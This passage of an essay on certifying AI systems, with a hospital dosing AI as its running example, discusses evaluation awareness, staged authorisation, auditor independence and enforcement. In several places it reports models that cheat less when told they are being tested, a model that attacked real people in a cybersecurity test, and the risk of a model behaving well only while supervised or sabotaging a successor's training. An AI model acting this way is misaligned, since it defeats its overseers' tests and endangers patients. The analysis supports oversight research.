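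There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When a line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. But a certifier who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its cheating on the task by a factor of about five.

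*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) shows how a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use can make a pass wrong. Suppose a certificate allows a model to deceive its users in at most 10% of cases, and tests find deception in 5%. If the model deceives 20 percentage points more often in use than in tests, the real rate is 25%, and it should have failed. Averaging over many kinds of test can't reveal the gap. If half the test cases are realistic and half are artificial, a model that misbehaves in all the realistic cases and none of the artificial ones gets the same average as one that misbehaves in half of each.

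The certifier therefore has to estimate the gap by giving the model the same tasks with and without signs of a test. Developers don't always publish these estimates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a review of Mythos 5.2's system card, mainly criticises Anthropic for reporting how often awareness of a test shaped the model's choices (in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5) but hardly anything about how its behaviour changed. A model that recognises a test may behave better, or it may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

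A failed test is still strong evidence. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the setting is a simulation. A certifier who dismissed it would be relying on the model to tell correctly, every time, whether a setting is real.

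Passing a test is weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested, and sometimes the certifier may have to refuse to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

The hospital could run a better test by sending the dosing AI live patient records while pharmacists set the actual doses, and then comparing the AI's doses with the pharmacists'. The records are real, so they contain none of the usual signs of a test. A capable model might still detect that patients' blood results never reflect the doses it chose, but this is much harder to detect than an artificial patient.

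### Approving changes in advance

Even a sound trial provides evidence only about the version tested. If a hospital treats 600 patients a week and the maker updates the AI every week, each version gets 600 patients, which can support a bound no stricter than 1 in 200. A certifier can freeze the software, repeat the examination after each update, or find a reason to trust the updates.

The FDA does the last of these for medical devices with a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. For the dosing AI, the process would work as follows:

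1. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model twice a year on new records from adults. They have to be specific, and the device must keep its intended use.
2. It writes a protocol for making them. This sets out where the new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how hospitals will receive it.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together. For example, more data from one hospital might improve the average dose but make the AI worse for patients elsewhere.
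4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and authorises both or asks for changes.
5. When the maker retrains the model, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the maker documents the change and releases it without another application. If it fails, the old version stays in use.
6. A change outside the plan, such as extending the AI to children, generally requires a new application.

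The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea when it exempts planned changes from its rule on substantial modifications.

Under such a plan, the maker and the FDA agree on the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, so the maker can't lower it for a disappointing update. Patients also get repairs sooner. But the maker runs the later tests itself, and each new version is another chance to pass by luck, as each extra requirement was in TÜV Austria's audits. Reusing the same test records makes this worse, because the maker gradually learns which changes score well on them. The protocol should require fresh records, and perhaps a stricter test for each successive update.

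A plan also helps little when another company makes the change. If the supplier of the underlying general-purpose model replaces it, the maker of the dosing AI can't have described the change in advance and would have to keep the old model or go back to the FDA.

### Learner plates for medical AI

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been running trials called AI Airlock since 2024 to learn what evidence it should ask for. Selected companies work with the regulator and the health service to test a product and the methods for judging it. Taking part doesn't count as approval. The first group included a Philips tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and a system from Newton's Tree that monitors hospital AI for changes in performance. Trials like these can expose a test that doesn't work, but they involve too few products to show which approval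 regime harms the fewest patients.

In September 2026 a commission set up by the MHRA went further and proposed staged authorisations for new AI models, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates, according to the government's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and it would gain fuller authorisation based on its record with real patients. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's life in place of a single approval, a public source of safety information on each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The government has not yet formally responded.

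The statistics of rare failures suggest how the stages might work for the dosing AI. The numbers here are only an illustration.

| Stage | Safeguard | Patients without a serious error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | A pharmacist approves every dose | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Restricted | A nurse confirms unusual doses, and the pump has a low limit | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Full | The hospital monitors results | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

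The hospital would have to count every dangerous dose the AI proposed, including those the pharmacist stopped. Otherwise, the pharmacist's corrections would hide the AI's errors. The AI could also enter the second stage with an error rate as high as 1 in 100, which would mean up to 30 serious errors among the next 3,000 patients, so the safeguards must be able to catch them.

Someone has to be held responsible for the errors that supervising pharmacists miss. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal disputes, welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. But she was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law. Her criticism is fair, because pharmacists in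 a staged system have to supervise a product when they know least about how it fails.

A general-purpose model might also detect that it is being supervised, and could behave well while a pharmacist approves every dose but differently afterwards. Hospitals could reduce this risk by continuing to check a random sample of doses after full authorisation, with nothing in the AI's inputs to show which doses will be checked.

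### How long a certificate should last

A certificate that never expires is cheap and predictable, and it suits a product that stays the same in stable surroundings. It suits the dosing AI poorly, because both the AI and its surroundings change. An expiry date forces a review, but the date is unrelated to when faults appear. If a fault appears at a random moment during a five-year certificate, it will last two and a half years on average before the next review, unless someone reports it first.

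Monitoring can be much faster when failures are visible and fairly frequent. Suppose the overdose rate at the hospital with 600 patients a week rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The hospital could suspend the AI if it saw at least three serious overdoses in ten weeks. It would see that many by chance in about 2% of ten-week periods at the old rate, and in about 94% at the new rate. But at the new rate, about six patients would suffer overdoses in those ten weeks. Ten such hospitals that pooled their reports could collect the same evidence in one week, although about as many patients would suffer overdoses.

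This depends on people noticing overdoses and reporting them. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed. Newton's Tree, which sells monitoring, says performance can change once systems are in routine use. The company has an interest in saying this, but the changes in patients and equipment described above make the claim very plausible.

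Monitoring is a poor basis for certifying systems whose first failure could be a disaster. Aircraft operators can't wait for crashes, so they must look for warning signs, such as cases where a backup had to take over. But there may be no useful warning before a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. For these systems, restrictions and independent backups have to provide most of the safety from the start, and a staged release mainly limits how many people a mistake can affect.

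The best arrangement for the dosing AI is probably a staged start followed by constant monitoring, with an expiry date in case the monitoring lapses. On expiry, sales of new units should stop before pumps already in use are switched off. Making full authorisation depend on the evidence also gives the maker a reason to collect it, which is needed because drug companies have often failed to finish follow-up studies once their products were on sale. Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach for driverless cars, with pilot projects to generate evidence, scheduled reviews of that evidence, and rules that change in response.

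Regulators could compare these arrangements by randomly assigning hospitals to use the same dosing AI under either a one-time certificate or a staged and monitored one. Both groups would use the same definition of a serious overdose and the same independent review of patient records. Independent review is essential because hospitals that monitor more closely will find more overdoses even if their patients are safer. If there were two overdoses per 10,000 patients under one certificate and one per 10,000 under the other, the trial would need roughly 190,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if results varied widely between hospitals.

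The trial should also record how long each fault lasted, how many patients it hurt before someone stopped it, and how many patients went without a useful system while it awaited approval. Regulators could check the original tests by comparing each certifier's predicted failure rate with the actual rate in the first year of use. If models that often recognised when they were being tested did much worse than predicted, and other models did not, certifiers would have a strong reason to stop accepting a clean test record from such models.

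## Who audits the certifiers?

Comparing a certifier's predictions with a year of results from real patients would expose a bad certifier, but a hospital has to decide whether to rely on the certificate before then. The hospital can't easily repeat the examination, but it can ask who chose the certifier, who pays it, what information it had access to, and whether anybody rechecks its work. The best experimental evidence on these questions comes from audits of factory pollution.

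### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire auditors, who measure the pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

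Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of an audit. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000.
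3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of the audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, the share was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

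About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting electricity, for large violations.

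The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. A higher fee does little if a factory can secretly pay the auditor more, and rechecks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired again.

### Copying the trial for AI

The maker of the dosing AI currently chooses and pays its notified body. A regulator could instead assign one at random and pay it from a levy on all device makers. This would be fairly easy to arrange for medical devices. It would be harder for frontier models because only a handful of organisations can examine one, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial.

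Rechecking is harder to apply to the dosing AI. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment as the auditors, but two laboratories testing the AI might choose different patients and reach different results without either being dishonest. The regulator would have to set the sampling method beforehand and hold back some patient records that neither the maker nor the first laboratory had seen.

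Rechecking 20% of examinations also works best on auditors who do many of them. If a recheck always exposes a false report, an auditor who files ten false reports has about an 11% chance of escaping detection (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). An auditor who examines only three frontier models a year and falsifies all three reports has a 51% chance (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Regulators should therefore probably recheck every examination of a frontier model.

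A regulator could more easily check whether results cluster just inside the passing limit, as the false readings did. If the pass mark for dosing systems were 90% and one laboratory's clients scored between 90% and 91% unusually often, the regulator would know to investigate that laboratory first.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than an outsider would, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The plane had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated a possible stall and relied on only one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

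Boeing had limited MCAS to moving part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't find out about the wider role until after the first crash, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups, which made its importance hard to see. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA reported potential undue pressure.

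The FAA could refuse approval, but it depended on the company to tell it when an earlier assessment no longer applied. A certifier of the dosing AI would have the same problem if the maker raised the maximum dose late in testing and left the old figure in the file. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with these employees. These changes address pressure from managers, but someone at the FAA still has to combine the partial information it receives.

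### PIP's announced inspections

The French company PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. At least 300,000 women received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body unconnected with the Austrian audits described earlier, had approved the company's design file and quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. It never tested an implant or inspected the business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the declared gel for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

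The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records, though they had to act on evidence of a fault. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, but the company said it was itself a victim of the fraud. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device makers at least once every five years.

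TÜV Rheinland examined what PIP showed it, but patients received something else. An AI company could do the same by submitting a safer model for certification and selling a cheaper one. Such a swap is easier to catch with software, because an inspector could take a pump from a ward without warning and compare its model's hash with the one on the certificate. But the hash wouldn't reveal that the company had dismissed the staff who were supposed to review overdose reports.

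### How browsers cut off DigiNotar

In July 2011 an attacker used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue at least 531 false website certificates. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed one that worked for any Google site, and it didn't warn the public or the browser makers. In August somebody used this certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the keys to accept for Google's sites, so it warned an Iranian user, who reported the problem on a Google forum.

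An authority normally revokes a certificate by adding its number to a public list. DigiNotar couldn't list all the forgeries, because its records were incomplete. Browsers at the time also usually accepted a certificate if they couldn't reach the list, and an attacker who controlled the connection could block access to it. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft therefore updated their browsers to reject all DigiNotar certificates.

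This protected people in Iran but also cut off DigiNotar's honest customers, including Dutch government services. Browser makers at first exempted certificates issued under the government's own scheme. Investigators then found that the attacker might have reached those systems too, and the government withdrew its support for the exemption in early September. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed the update in the Netherlands for a week so that officials could replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt later that month.

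DigiNotar had passed outside audits, yet investigators found weak passwords and no antivirus software on the servers they examined. The company also kept the break-in secret for several weeks. A certifier of medical AI should have to report a break-in or a faulty examination to the regulator immediately. Hospitals would also need notice before a certificate is withdrawn, like the week Microsoft gave Dutch officials, even though that delay left Dutch users exposed for longer.

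### What an AI auditor needs to see

In all three cases the examiner saw too little of what the company was doing. The same can happen when outsiders test only the finished version of a model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model in use inside the company might also interfere with the training of its successor long before outsiders see either model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use.

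An auditor of a frontier developer therefore needs access to the models the company uses internally, including versions from different stages of training. It should be able to run its own experiments on the weights, which may reveal whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. It also needs to see logs of internal use and to talk privately with staff, who know which tests the company skipped. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem.

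The auditor also has to be free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, and they saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know whether it has stopped other reviews.

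Finally, the company shouldn't control the auditor's pay. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that depends on a company for computing power or future access can still be pressured.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees much better access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this access "employee-like" and states that evaluators need expertise and independence, including no equity in the company they examine. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in more detail in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

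OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised similar access in September. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two OpenAI assessors. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

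| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training versions, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved employees, with OpenAI informed before substantive talks with others | Interviews are not among the listed access |
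| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Explaining the limits | METR can say whether it thinks redactions are justified | Apollo can explain how restrictions affect its conclusions | Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined |

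Under OpenAI's other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it, while Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work isn't much of an audit, though it may well make the models safer. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

METR's terms at Anthropic are better for an auditor. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships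 with them. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo is under a particularly restrictive rule on conversations: it can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from its own staff. Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI also asks, in its general principles, for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, if the delay has a limit.

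None of these arrangements gives the assessor the power to certify. METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model, and none of OpenAI's assessors can stop OpenAI. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of them.

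Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics attack some evaluators for their ties to the effective altruism movement. The pool of experts is small, and people often move between AI companies and the organizations that scrutinize them. One writer of the report on California's law by Ziosi and colleagues has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help.

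The Gujarat results suggest that changing who selects and pays evaluators could do more than searching for experts with no friends in the industry. But Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, whereas embedded evaluators spend weeks or months beside the people they assess. Rotating the evaluators would help, though Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same factory didn't prevent false reports under the old rules.

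Gyges goes a little too far in dismissing METR as a check, because published findings can put pressure on a company even if the evaluator can't block anything. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, which NPR reports raised concern in the field about AI systems building their successors. Regulators and legislators can act on such a report, but the evaluators can't make them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

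### Where proofs and logs can replace trust

A machine-checked proof would have made Boeing's late change much harder to miss. If the FAA had required a proof that MCAS never moved the tail by more than 0.6 degrees at a time, the proof would have failed when Boeing raised the limit to 2.5. But a proof about the software could not have corrected Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

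Public logs are better at exposing omissions. An AI developer could record a hash of each training version and each safety test as soon as it was complete. If the log listed 40 tests and the auditor received results from 37, the auditor could ask for the other three. But a test the company never logged would leave no trace, so the auditor would still need company employees who could report it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists human audits and whistleblower protection alongside audit trails and hardware checks.

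Evaluators could also use logs to protect their own work. If METR published a hash of its full report before Anthropic saw it, a court that later obtained the report could confirm that it had not been changed since.

Confidential computing could reduce how much a developer and an evaluator need to trust each other during a test. The developer supplies a model, the evaluator supplies questions, and both inspect the program that will run the model on the questions. Both receive the score, but neither sees the other's files, so the evaluator could keep its questions secret from a developer that might train its model to pass them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks recent chips can already support some forms of this, though probably not securely against every government.

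Auditing frontier models still involves much judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score may only show that the model learned in training to do well on that test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

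Publishing more of the evidence would let other experts challenge an evaluator's reasoning, but some of it could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. A regulator could give the confidential part to a second team that hadn't seen the first team's conclusions, and publish both verdicts. This would extend Gujarat's rechecks to judgements that can't be checked by measurement. If the two teams often disagreed, the regulator would know that a single evaluator's approval was unreliable.

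## Can uncertified systems be kept out of use?

A certifier has no influence over a developer who never applies for a certificate. How much this matters depends on the aim of the rule. Keeping uncertified AI out of hospitals, aircraft and power grids is a fairly modest aim, because governments know who operates them and already inspect them. Preventing uncertified AI from running anywhere, including on a criminal's laptop or in a foreign data centre, is far more ambitious. A government can achieve the first aim even if it can't achieve the second.

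### Sanctions on hospitals and their suppliers

An inspector can find an uncertified dosing AI by walking onto a hospital ward and comparing the pumps with a list of certificates. The hospital has an address, a licence and invoices for its equipment, and its staff can report an uncertified pump. Airlines and grid operators are just as easy to find.

Authorities can then fine the maker or order it to withdraw the product. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). The hospital may be liable too. If a patient died, its lawyers would struggle to explain why it had used a prohibited pump, and its insurer might refuse to pay. If an operator needs a permit, the regulator can suspend that permit.

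These sanctions work well mainly because the chance of getting caught is high. Suppose a company saves $2 million by skipping certification. If inspectors would catch it 80% of the time, any fine above $2.5 million (2 ÷ 0.8) makes skipping unprofitable on average. If they would catch it only 5% of the time, the fine has to exceed $40 million. For someone who runs a model at home, the chance of getting caught might be 1 in 10,000. Deterring that person from a gain of $2,000 would take a fine of $20 million, which they could never pay.

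Even in a hospital, a doctor can use a personal phone to ask an ordinary chatbot for a dose. The hospital can forbid this and block chatbots on its own computers, but it can't monitor every phone. Certification still keeps the chatbot from controlling the pump directly, so a person has to read the dose and enter it.

### How California suspended Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries. According to Cruise, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error also kept the car from detecting that it was already in the outermost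 lane.

Cruise needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and its staff met DMV officials the next day. Cruise (2024) later published an investigation of these events by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting, but nobody at the meeting mentioned it. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. The internet connection was poor, so the video may have frozen or gone blank at the crucial moment, and the officials left without realising that the car had moved again. They learned this from another government agency. Cruise didn't send the DMV the full video until ten days after the meeting.

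On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, which amount to complaints that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no set end date. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show how it had changed and tested its software, and say why it had not shared complete data at the start.

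Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. A regulator could likewise suspend the dosing AI only partly, by stopping it from controlling pumps but still letting pharmacists see its suggestions. This would do less harm to patients than switching it off.

The DMV could act in a day because one known company ran all the cars under permits. But the cars had stayed in service for three weeks after the crash, partly because the DMV lacked the most important fact. It helped that the city's transport, police and fire officials, who saw the same video without technical problems on 3 October, immediately asked about the second movement. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that two state agencies had overlapping powers over driverless cars. Such overlap can annoy companies, but it makes a fault less likely to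 go unnoticed because of one bad briefing.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators, but its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also noted that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. A written crash report had left out the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid $500,000, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it every year.

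The federal fines, including a separate civil penalty, came to about $2 million, according to CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records*. That is very little for a subsidiary of GM. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. It paused all its driving across the country, its chief executive left, and it cut 24% of its workforce. Suspension is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine for a company that needs a permit to operate.

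### Models that anyone can download

Suspension doesn't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity skills as of October. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on tests with public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

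If a government refused to certify a closed model because of what it could do, an open model might therefore be able to do the same within a year. The refusal would still give software companies some time to fix security flaws, but the delay would do little good if they didn't use it.

Running such a model is also getting cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that small models may be tuned to the tests, so the real gap could be somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that the price of the same language model performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

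This undermines any rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power. Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 chips today, and the law covers sites with 100 or more. If the number of chips needed fell tenfold every two years, the model would need only 10 after four years and one after six. (Prices also fall because companies compete, so hardware needs may fall more slowly.) Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would soon cover universities and small businesses, and eventually people's homes.

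### Chips that a mandate would miss

A rule built into new chips, such as an expiring licence, would not cover chips that people already own, or some of the new ones. The table compares the quantities in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and its later work on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

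| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 | Roughly 22 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia H200s that a 2026 US rule could let China buy | Up to 1 million |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (likely range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The figure for the total stock of chips is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the smuggled chips made up about 3% of it. A mandate that began in January 2027 would therefore leave at least 45 million H100-equivalents uncovered. New chips would soon outnumber these older ones, but the older ones would still be enough for hundreds of training runs at once, each using 100,000 H100s.

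A few companies own most of these chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, and about 10% in China. American inspectors could therefore check many of these chips by visiting five companies' data centres, without modifying the chips.

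Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated it at about 530,000 H100-equivalents based on chips that went missing on their way to buyers, and about 700,000 based on sellers in China's grey market. The two estimates are reasonably close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations, most of them still unproven in court, cover nearly 300,000. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

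Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling cases are still coming to court. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports on an indictment, unsealed on 8 December, alleging that an electronics executive conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company.

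Smuggled chips are a small share of the world's computing power but perhaps a third of China's, so a chip rule could work in most of the world and still fail in the country that most worried the people who proposed it. Governments also make exceptions to their rules. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a US rule from January could permit the sale of up to one million H200-class chips to China, more than the central estimate of the number smuggled.

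China can also make its own chips, though far fewer than it wants. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, which keeps a chip supplied with data. With only Chinese-made memory, its share could stay around 1% until 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also puts Huawei at about 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These low shares matter less for certification than for a race to build the best model, because one year of Huawei's output already exceeds the central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025 and would be ample for running uncertified models.

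None of this makes it harder to inspect a hospital, because the inspector checks whether the pump has a certificate, regardless of whether its chip is new, old, smuggled or Chinese.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

California's order had no force in other states, let alone abroad, and AI crosses borders more easily than cars do. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organisation that would certify countries:

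1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and each country's own regulator applies them to its companies.
2. The organisation audits how well each country does this, and certifies those that meet the standards.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling AI chips to those countries.
4. After a transition period, a country may have to put these trade rules into its own law to keep its certificate.

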